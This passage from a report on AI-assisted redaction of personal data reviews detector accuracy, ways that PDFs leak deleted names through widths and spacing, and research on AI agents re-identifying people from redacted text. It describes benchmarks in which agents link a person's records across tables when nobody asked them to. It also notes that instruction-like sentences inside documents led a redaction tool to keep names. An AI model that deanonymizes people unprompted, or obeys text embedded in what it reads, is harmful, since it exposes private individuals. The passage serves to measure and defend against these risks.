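There is less evidence on languages other than English. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested a small redaction model from OpenAI on 32 benchmarks in 14 languages. On customer-support messages, its F1 score was 0.60 in English and between 0.60 and 0.65 in French, German and Spanish. On a test of personal names in general text, it scored 0.40 in English, 0.27 in Hindi, 0.04 in Persian and 0.03 in Ukrainian. The model was much better at finding email addresses and telephone numbers, which have similar formats in most countries, than at finding names and postal addresses.

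Local training data can make up much of the difference. In *Redakto*, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) trained recognizers for German that reached an F1 of about 0.95 on emails and legal documents, where labeled text was plentiful. The recognizers scored lower on medical notes, where there were only 1,439 labeled identifiers.

### Scanned pages

A program that redacts a scan usually has to turn the image into text, find the identifiers, and work out where on the page to draw the boxes. Each step can fail. *LeakageBench* (Vijaya Kumar, Venkatesh and Yamshchikov, 2026) tested this on 500 pages of business documents, such as invoices, letters and emails. The better of two text-reading programs failed to recover 14.6% of the names, contact details and reference numbers, so a detector working from its text could not find them.

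GPT-5.5 worked from the image directly, with a tool that let it crop and enlarge parts of the page. By the researchers' measure, it still leaked at least one of these identifiers on 96.8% of pages. That figure overstates how much a reader could see. A box counted only if it had the right label and the area it shared with the correct box was at least 75% of the area the two covered together. Of the 4,315 identifiers, GPT-5.5 left only about 23 completely untouched. Nearly all its other failures were boxes that overlapped the identifier but fitted badly. A box that is too large still hides the text, while one that is too small may leave letters showing. The score does not distinguish between these errors, so it does not show how many pages a reader could exploit.

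### Text that looks like an instruction

A language model receives its rule and the document as one stream of text, so it can treat a sentence in the document as part of the rule. Suppose Hoyt's letter ended with "Please keep the name Tarrant exactly as I have spelled it." Hoyt would mean this for Dr. Weems's receptionist, but a model might follow it and leave the name in.

Pham and colleagues tested this on Clio, a tool that Anthropic uses to summarize conversations with its Claude models while leaving out private details. The unusual names used in the tests were up to four times as likely to appear in the summaries when the conversation contained text worded as an instruction. These instructions were innocent requests, but someone who wanted to keep a name from being redacted could add one deliberately.

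Pattern rules and trained recognizers do not follow instructions, which is another reason to combine them with a language model. If the program masks whatever any detector marks, a sentence that misleads the language model cannot undo a mark from the recognizer. The protection is weakest for a rare surname that the other detectors also miss. Searching the text for the names in the patient's record would catch many of these surnames.

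### Hosted and local models

A hosted model runs on another company's computers, so a hospital that uses one to redact a letter has to send out the unredacted text. *Redacting Personal Data* recommends redacting documents before sending them to a hosted model for some other task. The model's provider, the application's logs and the stored records of each call then receive placeholders instead of the sensitive details. The hospital cannot follow this advice when the hosted model does the redacting.

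A contract can reduce the risk. Palacios and colleagues used hosted models under a health-privacy agreement that barred the provider from keeping the notes or training on them. The hospital still had to rely on the provider to honor the agreement and keep its systems secure. Burkin notes that institutional policies and the terms attached to research data often forbid sending notes to hosted services, so some hospitals do not have this option.

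A hospital can instead run the model on its own computers. Burkin ran the language model Gemma 4 on a single workstation with a 16-gigabyte graphics card. It processed a short nursing note in 0.4 seconds and a discharge summary in 7.5 seconds. Cost is a weak reason to choose either option, because Sonnet cost less than a cent per note in the Texas study. No test in this report compares Gemma with the best hosted models on the same notes, so a hospital would have to measure how much recall, if any, it loses by running the model locally.

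As a compromise, Posada and colleagues had a hosted model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label about 13,000 notes, then used the labels to train a much smaller recognizer that can run inside a hospital. This exposes only the training notes to the hosted model, but recall, averaged across categories, fell from 90% to 81%.

Even with a local model, text from the letter can end up in the hospital's own logs, which may be open to many more employees than the patient's file. Burkin's detectors report only the position and category of each identifier, so his program's logs and error messages never contain a patient's name.

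## Deleting the text from the file

Once the hospital has decided which passages to remove, ordinary software has to delete them from the file. Anyone can inspect the file afterward to check that they are gone. The deletion still often fails, because a file holds much more than the words a reader sees.

### How a PDF stores a page

A PDF is a collection of objects. Some hold fonts, images or facts about the document, and others hold the instructions for drawing each page. Suppose the hospital saves Dr. Hoyt's letter as a PDF and a clerk draws a black rectangle over "Tarrant". The page's instructions might then include these lines:

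```
BT /F1 12 Tf 72 700 Td
[(Mrs. Tarrant is the on)-3(ly veterinarian)] TJ ET
0 0 0 rg 97 697 36 12 re f
```

The first line sets a 12-point font and a starting position. The second prints the words and moves the end of "only" by three thousandths of the font size. The third draws a solid black rectangle 36 points wide. A PDF viewer follows the lines in order, so the rectangle hides the name on the screen. But the second line still contains the name, so a reader can select and copy it.

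AI systems can pick up such text by accident. Wermelinger (2025), in *Invisible Ink*, points out that programs that summarize PDFs or answer questions about them first extract the text, including any that is invisible on the page. A summary of the letter could therefore name Joan Tarrant even though the rectangle covers her name.

A scanned letter is a picture of the page, and character-recognition software often adds an invisible layer of text over it so that people can search the document. If the clerk blacks out the name in the picture but doesn't remove it from the text layer, a search for "Tarrant" will still find it.

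Even truly deleting text from a PDF may leave the old text in the file. *A case study in PDF forensics* (Wyatt, 2025) explains that PDF software can save an edit by adding it to the end of the file. A viewer reads from the end and shows the latest version, but the earlier one stays in the file, where anyone with the right tools can recover it.

The international PDF standard, which Wermelinger quotes, requires redaction software to "remove all traces of the specified content". This is hard because the same name can appear in many parts of a file.

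### Where a deleted word can survive

The table lists places that a program may overlook after it has deleted a name from the page itself.

| Part of the file | What can remain there |
|---|---|
| Earlier revisions | The whole page as it was before redaction |
| Invisible text layer | Words that software recognized in a scan |
| Text for screen readers | A second copy of a phrase, or a description of an image |
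| Bookmarks and link names | A heading or web address that contains the name |
| Comments and form fields | Notes, their authors' names and typed answers |
| Attachments | The original document or a spreadsheet |
| Page thumbnails | A small picture of the unredacted page |
| Document metadata | Title, author, subject and keywords |
| Image metadata | The photographer's location, or a folder path with a username |
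| Embedded fonts | The shapes of letters that the visible text no longer uses |

The leak in the last row comes from the font. To save space, a PDF may include only the letters that the document uses. In Wermelinger's example, "John" is deleted from the sentence "His name was John", but the font still includes a capital J. Nothing left on the page uses that letter, so a reader can guess the initial.

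Some of these leaks were in well-known documents. Bookmarks in the European Union's vaccine contract with AstraZeneca exposed redacted funding details, and the index of a deposition of Ghislaine Maxwell, an associate of Jeffrey Epstein, revealed redacted information.

Word-processor files carry extra risks because they can contain tracked changes, comments and the names of previous editors. In 2003 the British government published a dossier on Iraq as a Word file, and a researcher used its revision log to identify the officials who had worked on it. Adhatarao and Lauradoux (2021), in *Exploitation and Sanitization of Hidden Data in PDF Files*, recount the case.

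In a spreadsheet, a name can survive in a hidden row, column or sheet. A chart pasted into a report or slide may also bring the whole spreadsheet with it. Route Fifty's *NSA urges use of better redaction methods* (2006) describes a federal agency that handed out conference CDs with a classified object embedded in a PowerPoint presentation. The raw text of an email can also include an attachment as a long block of encoded characters, which a reader can turn back into the original file.

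Adhatarao and Lauradoux examined 39,664 PDFs from the websites of 75 security agencies in 47 countries. A third of the files revealed who had created them. Only seven agencies had removed hidden data from any of their files, and 65% of those cleaned files still contained sensitive information. The researchers looked mainly for authors' names and details of their software, so the 65% is not a failure rate for redactions. It shows that organizations with good reason to be careful often clean only part of a file.

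### What the gap reveals

Suppose the clerk uses a better program, which deletes the surname and leaves no copy anywhere else. To keep the rest of the line in place, the program puts a spacer where the name was:

```
[(Mrs. )-2943( is the on)-3(ly veterinarian)] TJ
```

The name is gone, but the spacer that replaced it is exactly as wide as "Tarrant" was. In most fonts, letters have different widths, so the spacer's width rules out most candidate words.

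Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2023), in *Story Beyond the Eye*, list the widths for Times New Roman, in units of which 2,048 equal the font size. A lower-case "m" is 1,593 units wide. The letters "a", "c" and "e" are each 909, "n" and "p" are 1,024, "r" is 683, and "i", "l" and "t" are 569. The word "martian" therefore measures:

1,593 + 909 + 683 + 569 + 569 + 909 + 1,024 = 6,256

In lower case, "templar" and "mineral" also measure 6,256, while "cat" measures 2,387. At 12 points, each of the three longer words leaves a gap about half an inch wide, and "cat" leaves a gap of about a fifth of an inch. A reader who measures the longer gap can rule out "cat" and every other word of a different width.

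A gap is most revealing when there are few candidates. Imagine that a resident of Cobb's Ferry knows that Dr. Hoyt's letter is about one of six women:

| Surname | Width in Times New Roman |
|---|---|
| Lee | 3,069 |
| Mercer | 5,914 |
| Tarrant | 6,028 |
| Barlow | 6,030 |
| Fitzgerald | 8,304 |
| Whitcomb | 8,645 |

Only Tarrant and Barlow fit the gap, and a very exact measurement might tell them apart. If every American surname were a candidate, many more names would fit.

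When several words fit the gap, the rest of the sentence can help to choose among them. Width cannot distinguish "martian", "templar" and "mineral", but only "mineral" is likely in "the spring is rich in ___ salts". A language model could rank the candidates by how well each fits the sentence. It could also propose the candidates, which Bland and colleagues left to a person.

*Towards Quantifying The Privacy Of Redacted Text* (Gusain and Leith, 2024) proposes measuring privacy by using a language model to generate many complete versions of a redacted text. A redaction protects more when many different completions are plausible. An attacker could generate the same list and discard every completion of the wrong width. Bland and colleagues found the language models of their time too imprecise to predict redacted words, but expected models such as GPT-4 to make attacks much more effective, especially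 on redactions several words long. Models have improved much since then, so Bland and colleagues' results probably understate the present risk.

The basic idea is older than these models. In 2004 Daniel Lopresti and Lawrence Spitz described a way to fit letters by hand into a gap in a scanned page. That May, David Naccache and Claire Whelan demonstrated software that automated much of the work of identifying a blacked-out word in a presidential briefing. Markoff (2004) reported in *Illuminating Blacked-Out Words* that they were highly confident in their answer. They worked out the font, measured the gap, and used the context to cut 1,530 possible words to seven.

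### How Word's spacing adds to the leak

Bland and colleagues found a second clue in files made with Microsoft Word's "Save as PDF" command. The letter widths Word uses to lay out a page differ slightly from those in the PDF's font. As Word writes each line, it adds up the differences from left to right. When the total exceeds three thousandths of the font size, Word moves the next letter to correct it and starts counting again.

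The −3 in the middle of "only" is a correction of this kind. Its size and position depend on the letters before it, including those in "Tarrant". If a program deletes the name but not the later corrections, they still contain information about it. An attacker can put each candidate name into a simulated copy of the line and keep the names that produce the same corrections as those left in the file. The researchers' program, Edact-Ray, tested 80,000 candidates a second on an old laptop.

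They found that a surname in a typical Word-made PDF leaked about 13 bits, enough to halve the field 13 times and pick one person out of about 8,000. That figure treats all 151,671 surnames on their list as equally common. In practice an attacker would guess the most common name that fits, so the researchers also ran the test with names in proportion to their frequency on voter rolls. On that basis a surname carries 13.1 bits in total, and the leaks in 10-point type were:

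| How the PDF was made | Times New Roman: bits leaked | Times New Roman: correct guesses | Calibri: bits leaked | Calibri: correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spacing corrections, as in Google Docs | 7.8 | 28% | 11.4 | 66% |
| Word 2007–2016 | 10.8 | 59% | 12.2 | 81% |
| Word 2019–2021 | 10.4 | 53% | 12.1 | 79% |

Calibri leaks more because its letters come in more widths. In Courier, where every character has the same width, the gap reveals only the number of letters, which is 2.7 bits of information.

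Redacting a first name along with the surname makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it. A full name carries 19.6 bits of information, and older versions of Word leaked up to 15.9 of them when the text was in Calibri. The remaining 3.7 bits are equivalent to about 13 equally likely names. Because some names are much more common than others, an attacker who picks the most common name that fits is right 38% of the time.

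Numbers are safer because digits nearly always have the same width. The gaps left by Joan Tarrant's record number and telephone number reveal only how many digits they had.

### Eleven redaction tools

To see what an ordinary user would get, the researchers searched Google for redaction tools and tested the 11 that appeared in the first five pages of results.

| What remained in the file | Tools |
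|---|---|
| All the text | PDFescape Online, PDFzorro |
| Exact width and spacing corrections | PDFelement, PDF Studio, Foxit, Nitro |
| Width | Brava, pdfSweep |
| Approximate width, in a picture of the page | Rapid Redact, redactpdf.com, Adobe Acrobat |

Some results depended on the settings. PDFzorro had a mode that converted pages to pictures, and Acrobat kept the exact width and the corrections if the user postponed saving. Adobe told the researchers that Acrobat does not convert pages to pictures, but their tests indicated that it did.

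They then looked in an archive of about 10 million public US court filings and found 6,541 redacted names, across 710 documents, that anyone could copy out in full without guessing.

Names that software had actually deleted were harder to recover. The researchers tried to identify 769 of them in freedom-of-information releases and reports by government inspectors. Edact-Ray found at least one matching name for 348, but narrowed the list to a single name in only three cases. The median list had 494 names in the freedom-of-information releases and 1,081 in the inspectors' reports. The researchers estimated that the program returned a list without the true name in about 17% of cases. They concluded that the method is better at ruling names out than at discovering them.

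Redacted words were easier to recover when the list of candidates was short. In a collection of historical records, nine redactions hid nationalities, and the researchers had only 509 possibilities to test. They narrowed five of the nine to a single word. A hospital should therefore worry less about a stranger with a list of all American names than about a neighbor, colleague or AI agent that can first reduce the candidates to a few dozen people.

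### What vendors have changed

By 2023, the two tools that had left the text in place no longer did so. Microsoft and Adobe had acknowledged that the width and spacing attacks were possible, but Bland and colleagues knew of no change that would do much to prevent them.

Later documentation gives little sign that developers treat width as a problem. iText's (2025) release notes for pdfSweep list better handling of overlapping characters and a fix for invalid data left after redaction, but do not mention the gap left by the deleted text. The *Tutorial* for pdfbeaver, an open-source programming library, recommends a spacer that keeps the next word in its original place, which preserves the width exactly. SecureRedact's *How secure PDF redaction works* describes a newer product that is supposed to strip or rearrange the character positions, which would stop the leak if it works as advertised.

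### Removing the text and its traces

The safest defense is to replace the sensitive words before anyone makes the PDF. The US National Security Agency's *Redacting with Confidence* (2005) gives the steps for Word. The clerk works on a copy, turns off tracked changes, and deletes every sensitive item and all comments. The clerk then pastes the result into a new blank document, switches off the options for copying metadata, comments and the source file, and converts the document to PDF. Word calculates its spacing corrections from the replacement text, so they contain no information about the original words. Bland and colleagues consider replacing the text first to be probably the only perfectly secure method.

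The NSA's guidance suggests replacing deleted text with the same amount of filler, such as a row of Xs, to keep the page layout unchanged. This weakens the redaction because, if a clerk types one X for each letter of a surname, a reader can count the Xs to learn its length.

A fixed-length placeholder hides the length of a deleted name. If the clerk replaces every name with [NAME] and lets the text reflow, "Lee" and "Fitzgerald" look the same. Readers can still see where names appeared and how often. They may also lose track of who is who, unless the hospital numbers the placeholders.

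Sometimes the hospital has only the PDF. The 2022 draft of *Story Beyond the Eye* recommends redacting the entire line that contains a name, if possible. Otherwise, software should round the gap to a fixed width and remove the spacing corrections from the rest of the text. Both methods change more of the page than the name, and courts or agencies may have rules against that. Redacting the whole line also removes harmless words.

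Converting each page to a picture removes the text instructions, fonts and exact positions in one step. The black box has to become part of the picture, and it should be a solid box rather than a blur because software can sometimes recover blurred text. Wyatt found that the Justice Department had done this correctly in the files he sampled from its main Epstein release of December 2025, and that the text that readers copied out that month came from older department PDFs.

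A picture of the page still shows the gap, though less precisely. Bland and colleagues tested 235,560 names in 12-point Times New Roman. Exact positions produced an average of 2,017 different widths, or about 11 bits of information. At 300 dots per inch, a common scanning resolution, there were 252 widths, or about 8 bits. Doubling the resolution to 600 dots per inch revealed slightly more, with 377 widths. The figures for pictures may be too low, because shades of gray at the edges of letters can reveal positions to within a fraction of a dot. In the Cobb's Ferry example, "Mercer" and "Tarrant" differ by almost three dots at 300 dots per inch, so a reader could still tell them apart, but "Tarrant" and "Barlow" differ by only a twentieth of a dot.

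Pictures also make files larger and prevent readers from searching the text or using a screen reader. The hospital can make the text searchable again by running character recognition on only the redacted pictures. Reusing the old text layer would bring the name back. The new layer may contain recognition errors, and the gap in the picture remains.

Wermelinger prefers to build a new PDF that contains only the material the publisher wants to keep. The program leaves out anything it does not recognize, so it does not have to recognize every place where a name might be, as a program that deletes dangerous material must. The new file can keep searchable text and links, but the program must still avoid copying the original spacing.

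Last, the hospital should strip the metadata from the document and its images, and check that the file name reveals nothing sensitive. Adhatarao and Lauradoux found that ExifTool, which online forums often recommend, cleans the document's metadata but leaves other hidden data in place. Of the tools they tried, Acrobat's cleaning function was the most thorough. That function is separate from Acrobat's redaction tool, and it does not fix gaps that reveal the deleted text.

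### Checking the finished file

The Free Law Project's *X-Ray* is a free program that searches PDFs for rectangles on top of text. It is fast enough to check millions of files, so a court could run it on every filing before publication. Bland and colleagues built a similar checker that then draws each page twice, once with its text and once without. If the two pictures are identical at a word's position, something is covering that word.

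A clean result from X-Ray rules out only this kind of failure. In a presentation on the tool, the Free Law Project also tells users to check the table of contents, the index and the metadata.

The hospital knows what it removed, so it can search the finished file for each item. For Hoyt's letter, that means searching for "Tarrant", the record number and the telephone number. A plain text search is not enough because PDFs often compress their contents. Whoever runs the search has to decompress the file first, then search every part of it, including earlier revisions and attachments.

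It also helps to check the file with more than one program. When Wyatt ran two common tools on 4,085 PDFs, they reported different format versions for about 3,600 of them because one tool ignored later revisions. He also found metadata that ordinary PDF software could not detect because the latest revision no longer pointed to it. The metadata contained only processing dates and software names, but a patient's name could survive in the same way.

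None of these searches detects a revealing gap. To test for one, the hospital can prepare the letter twice, once with "Tarrant" and once with a name of a very different length, such as "Lee", and redact both copies the same way. Apart from timestamps and automatic file numbers, the two results should be identical. If the words after the gap are in different positions, or the spacing corrections differ, the released file still contains information about the name.

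## How AI works out removed facts from what is left

Suppose the hospital has deleted every marked item from Dr. Hoyt's letter, and the finished file contains no trace of them. The hospital also masked the patient's occupation. Two sentences of the released letter now read:

> [NAME] is the only [JOB] in [TOWN] and has not worked since the fire at her clinic in February. Her daughter tells me that she is drinking again.

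An AI system can fill a blank using the words around it. People who have clinics are usually doctors, dentists or veterinarians, so [JOB] has only a few likely values. The system can also infer facts the letter does not state. The patient's daughter is old enough to discuss her mother's drinking with a doctor, so the patient is probably at least in her late thirties. The system can then name the patient by combining these clues with outside sources. A search for clinics that burned in February might lead to a local news story about Joan Tarrant.

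Each attack can succeed where the others fail. The two sentences don't make "Tarrant" more likely than any other surname, so a program that only fills blanks will hardly ever recover it. A program that finds the news story gets the name, job and town from it without first guessing any of them.

### Filling a blank

Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, built a program to restore the masked text in documents. For each blank, it searches a collection of background documents for relevant passages. A language model then uses those passages and the text around the blank to guess the missing words. The program writes each guess into the document before it tries the next blank, so a correct guess can help with later ones.

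The table shows how often it restored the exact words, depending on what it could search.

| Documents the attacker could search | Wikipedia biographies | Court rulings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 1% |
| General background | 8% | 11% |
| Background and the originals of other masked documents | 10% | 14% |
| All of these and the original of this document | 80% | 66% |

According to the paper's summary, the program can recover up to 80% of masked passages, but it reaches that rate only when the attacker has the unredacted original. This can happen when officials release several copies of a document with different redactions, as they did with the Rwanda memo. Without the original, the program restored at most 14% of the blanks in either collection. With nothing to search, it restored none of the direct identifiers in the court rulings.

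In a later paper, *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, the same researchers (Charpentier and Lison, 2025) tested a model that reasons before it answers. They also combined guesses from several runs that filled the blanks in different orders. On the court rulings, the model restored 15.3% of blanks with general background documents and 57.2% with the originals. A version without the reasoning step restored 14.5% and 48.7%. Reasoning therefore helped mainly when the attacker's files already contained the answer, although the model was small and a larger one might gain more.

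Removed facts are much easier to work out from a short list of options. In *BodhiPromptShield*, Ma, Wu and Yan (2026) blanked out one value in each of 1,237 sensitive facts, then gave a language model the redacted document and four possible values of the same kind. When the value no longer appeared in the document, the model still chose correctly 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Human readers, who had no list of options, judged that someone could still infer 24% to 53% of the facts.

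*SurrogateShield* (2026) reports a much lower figure. In a small trial of 100 queries, a Claude model correctly recovered 1.53% of the personal details hidden behind placeholders, again without a list of options. The two papers used different texts and models, so comparing their results gives only a rough idea of how much a shortlist helps. Real attackers often have a shortlist, like the Cobb's Ferry resident with six women in mind.

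### Inferring an unstated attribute

In *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much a language model could still infer about each person in a redacted document. They counted the personal details that a reader could learn about each person from the original, then calculated the share that the model could no longer infer, which they called the person's protection rate.

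The two original sentences from Hoyt's letter give five details about Joan Tarrant: her name, sex, job, town and the fact that she is a mother. The redacted version still reveals her sex and that she is a mother. If the model cannot guess the other three, her protection rate is three out of five, or 60%. The original also gives her daughter's sex and place in the family. Both remain after redaction, so the daughter's rate is zero. The average for the two women is 30%.

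Oh and colleagues used 144 European court rulings and 531 synthetic online posts, together describing 1,712 people. In some tests the redactor masked more than 90% of the marked passages, yet the protection rate was only 33%. Methods that focused on the main person in a document left everyone else more exposed. They also cite an earlier study in which 66.3% of personal attributes could still be inferred after a recognizer had masked the text.

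These figures do not measure how many people an attacker could name. The 15 kinds of detail include sex and nationality, which often remain after masking, but millions of people share them. A low protection rate means that many clues remain, and the danger is greater when fewer people fit all of them.

### Adding up the clues

Suppose a redacted record from the United States, with about 340 million people, still reveals three facts. The person lives in a town that holds one in 3,400 Americans, has a job that one in 2,000 people hold, and was born in a known month. The number of people who fit shrinks with each fact:

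- 340,000,000 ÷ 3,400 = 100,000 people in the town
- 100,000 ÷ 2,000 = 50 people with the job
- 50 ÷ 12 ≈ 4 people born in that month

The town provides 11.7 bits of identifying information, the job 11.0 and the month 3.6, for a total of 26.3. Singling out one American takes 28.3 bits, and the missing two bits correspond to the four people who still match.

The calculation assumes that the facts are independent, meaning that the job is as common in this town as in the whole country and that people who hold it are equally likely to be born in any month. In practice, facts are often related. If the town is a center of the trade and the job is ten times as common there, 500 residents hold it and about 42 of them share the birth month. Some facts add almost nothing to the others, as when a record says that someone works at a school and then that she teaches.

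An attacker may also infer a fact incorrectly. If each of the three facts is 90% likely to be right, and the errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. In the other 27% of cases, the true person is not among the four people identified.

An attacker who works out the town and the job can identify Joan Tarrant without the arithmetic, because the letter says she is the only person in that town who does that job.

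### When one AI redacts and another investigates

Lermen and colleagues tested whether AI could do a skilled investigator's work from start to finish. In their main experiment, one AI system removed the direct identifiers from a person's profile and another tried to identify the person.

Researchers started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities they knew because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They had a language model summarize each user's posts and remove names, usernames, personal web addresses and other unique identifiers. An AI agent, a model that can run web searches and decide what to look up next, then tried to name each user from the summary. It named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each profile cost between one and four dollars.

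The researchers' rules left institutions, interests and the names of people the user knew in the redacted summaries, so the experiment is better evidence against removing only direct identifiers than against AI redaction in general. A redactor that followed the hospital's web-search rule would have removed many of those facts.

The users had also published their own names, and Lermen and colleagues say their profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. In two smaller groups of Reddit users, the agent named 25% to 52% of people, and 72% to 90% of those names were right.

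The agent depended on web search engines, so the researchers could not tell how much of its success came from the model. To find out, they built a separate four-stage method and ran it on a fixed collection of profiles. It started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News users.

In the extraction stage, a language model turns each person's posts into a summary of identifying facts. The search stage converts the summaries into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and retrieves the candidates whose embeddings are closest to those of the person sought. Summaries with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. In the reasoning stage, a language model compares the retrieved candidates with the person sought and picks the best match or none. The calibration stage gives each match a confidence score so the attacker can discard doubtful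 matches. A stricter cutoff raises precision and lowers recall.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older method, adapted from the Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extraction and search, with a simple confidence measure | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The rise from 0.1% to 45.1% may overstate the improvement, because the older method was a weak baseline for this task. Its designers built it for film ratings, but here it had to work from a list of 332 attributes such as cities, employers and programming languages. The rise from 4.4% to 45.1% is more informative, since both methods started from the same summaries.

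A larger pool of candidates gave people only limited protection. When the researchers increased it from 1,000 to 89,000, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% to 55%. How much a person had written mattered more in a test on Reddit film discussions, where the researchers split each user's comments into two profiles and tried to match them. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users whose profiles had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

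### Partly redacted interviews

The Hacker News users had never asked for anonymity, but another study tested AI on interviews that had been redacted for release. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with people about how they use AI at work, after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists. Twenty-four of these interviews discussed published work, and an AI agent with web search found the specific publication discussed in six of them. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

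Li checked the matches by comparing the interviews with the publications. Some publications were theses or dissertations, which have a single author, so they identified the interviewee. Others had several authors and narrowed the search to a small group. The agent was highly confident about a seventh match, but Li rejected it because the project was probably still under review.

Lermen and colleagues later ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists' interviews. It named a person for 11 of them and gave no name for the other 22. The researchers had no list of the real participants, so they too judged the matches by hand. They counted nine as correct and two as wrong. In both wrong matches, the interview contradicted the career of the person named.

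These success rates apply only to scientists who described their research. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) applied Li's attack to all 1,250 interviews and found verifiable evidence of identity in 53, or about 4%. Some of those matches identified a small group rather than one person. Li and a colleague found 43 verified matches in the same collection. Most participants stayed anonymous in these tests, and those with distinctive public work faced much of the risk.

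Being identified could hurt the interviewees. Li notes that some of them criticized colleagues, admitted doubts about their own skills or described uses of AI that might break their employers' rules. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw interviews and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It then clarified the consent terms on the dataset's page.

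Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 synthetic interviews from public facts about real people. Because they knew whom each interview described, they could measure success without relying on hand-checked guesses. They removed direct identifiers, then tested 15 combinations of models and settings. The five best combinations named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. The rate would probably be lower for ordinary people, because everyone in the collection had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit and had a page elsewhere online.

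Wen and Li then ran an automatic masking program on 143 interviews in which at least one model had already identified the person. The program changed only 0.42% of the characters, because most of the identifying facts were in ordinary phrases that contained no name. The models' average success rate fell from 75% to 62%, and at least one model could still identify the person in 85.3% of the interviews.

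### Old releases and unrequested identifications

Ko and colleagues asked whether AI agents could repeat two famous identifications without the original investigators' specialized work. For the Netflix data, they drew groups of 1,000 subscribers and gave the agent a few of one subscriber's ratings, with some stars and dates altered. The agent had to find that subscriber's full record in the group.

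With only two ratings, an agent running GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the older method. This comparison slightly favors GPT-5 because the researchers had shifted dates by up to 21 days, while this version of the older method tolerated a difference of only 14. With a 21-day tolerance, the older method scored 60.2%. Claude 4.5 scored 53.3%, so not every model beat the older method. With eight ratings, all the methods found at least 97% of the records. Groups of 1,000 are also much easier to search than the full Netflix release.

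The other test used web searches that AOL, an internet company, released in 2006 with numbers in place of users' names. Ko and colleagues excluded the search histories of people who had searched for their own names or otherwise identified themselves. From the rest, they chose 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. In ten of the 40, a Gemini agent with web access named a specific person and the researchers could confirm the match from public evidence.

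The researchers picked histories with many clues, so ten out of 40 is not an estimate for AOL users in general. But when an agent attaches a name to a search history, it can also link that person to searches about illness, lawsuits, debt or family trouble.

In these tests, the agent's task was to identify someone. Ko and colleagues built a benchmark, InferLink, to test whether agents also do this when nobody asks them to. Each case has two invented tables of ten records each, and exactly one person appears in both. One table has no direct identifiers. The user asks an ordinary question, such as whether customers who write more reviews also spend more, and the researchers check whether the agent links that person's two records.

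Claude 4.5 linked the records in 16 of 20 cases when the shared clues were personal habits, 16 of 20 when they combined habits with times and places, and 14 of 20 when they were times and places alone. GPT-5 linked them in zero to five of 20 cases, depending on the clues. When the user explicitly asked for a match without naming anyone, GPT-5 found it in 16 to 18 cases.

The benchmark makes such links likely because its tables are tiny and it includes only tasks that require information from both. A hospital analyst who asks an agent to compare two real tables would usually have many more records and no guarantee that anyone appears in both. But the analyst might not notice that the agent had identified a patient along the way. A privacy instruction reduced Claude's average rate of unrequested links from 77% to 7%, though Claude completed the task slightly less well.

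Ko and colleagues also gave an agent 30 masked ChatGPT conversations from their own group of at most 12 possible users. The agent correctly named one user by combining workplace, research topic, rough location and the dates of events across several conversations, although no single message revealed who the person was.

### Memory or inference

A model might name someone because it saw the original text in training, and its success would then be weak evidence of how it would do on redacted documents that have never been public. Charpentier and Lison acknowledge this problem, since the Wikipedia biographies and court rulings they masked are also online in full. The AOL histories have also been public since 2006.

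In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found that longer reasoning helps a model remember people it knows only slightly. With longer reasoning, the share of Reddit users Claude Fable 5.2 identified among those it rated "a little familiar" rose from 8% to 38%. This weakens an argument by Lermen and colleagues that memory alone cannot explain their method's results. Their evidence was that recall at 99% precision rose from 36% to 45% when the models reasoned for longer.

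Wen and Li separated the two explanations more directly by turning off web search. Three models with downloadable weights still named the right person in 15% to 28% of the interviews. One of them, Kimi K3, relied on memory for some people and on search for others. In some of the interviews it got right with search on, it had searched for the person's name before any result mentioned it, and it still got 81% of these right with search off. In others, the name had first appeared in a search result, and it got only 25% of these right with search off.

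A model can use its memory to identify the writer of a text it has never seen. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 some 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. It had no web access and no list of candidates, yet it named the right reviewer for 55% of them. The reviews had never been public, so the model could not have memorized them, but it had probably read other work by the same people. Success depended heavily on that familiarity. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right author for 92% of stories by writers it said it knew well, and for none of 91 stories by unknown writers.

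Joan Tarrant has probably published too little for a model to recognize her, so the main danger to her is a search that finds the fire. Dr. Hoyt wrote the letter, and a model might recognize a doctor with hundreds of articles or forum posts from a page of prose. That would again point to the patient's town. Deleting Hoyt's name or cutting off the model's web access would not prevent it from recognizing the doctor.

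### When the name is wrong

An agent can make a detailed, plausible case for the wrong person. In Wen and Li's tests, some agents found the right name in a search result but settled on a different answer. In 81.6% of these instances, they named another specific person rather than leaving the identity open.

The models' own confidence ratings can filter out many errors. Six of the model configurations with web search often listed several candidates for one interview, and only 18% to 45% of all their candidates were right. Among the candidates they rated "high" or "very high", 89% to 97% were right. But a rating that is reliable in one setting may not be in another. With web search, 99% of DeepSeek-V4 Flash's "very high" answers were correct. Without search, it gave high ratings to a larger share of its answers, and only 55% of the "very high" ones were correct.

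False matches also become a bigger problem when most of the people an attacker is looking for are not in the collection. For example, a program might correctly match 45% of the people who are in the collection and find a false match for 0.5% of people, whether or not they are in it. If it looks for 10,000 people who are all in the collection, it makes 4,500 correct matches and 50 wrong ones, for a precision of 99%. If only 100 of the 10,000 are there, it makes 45 correct matches and about 50 wrong ones, for a precision of 47%.

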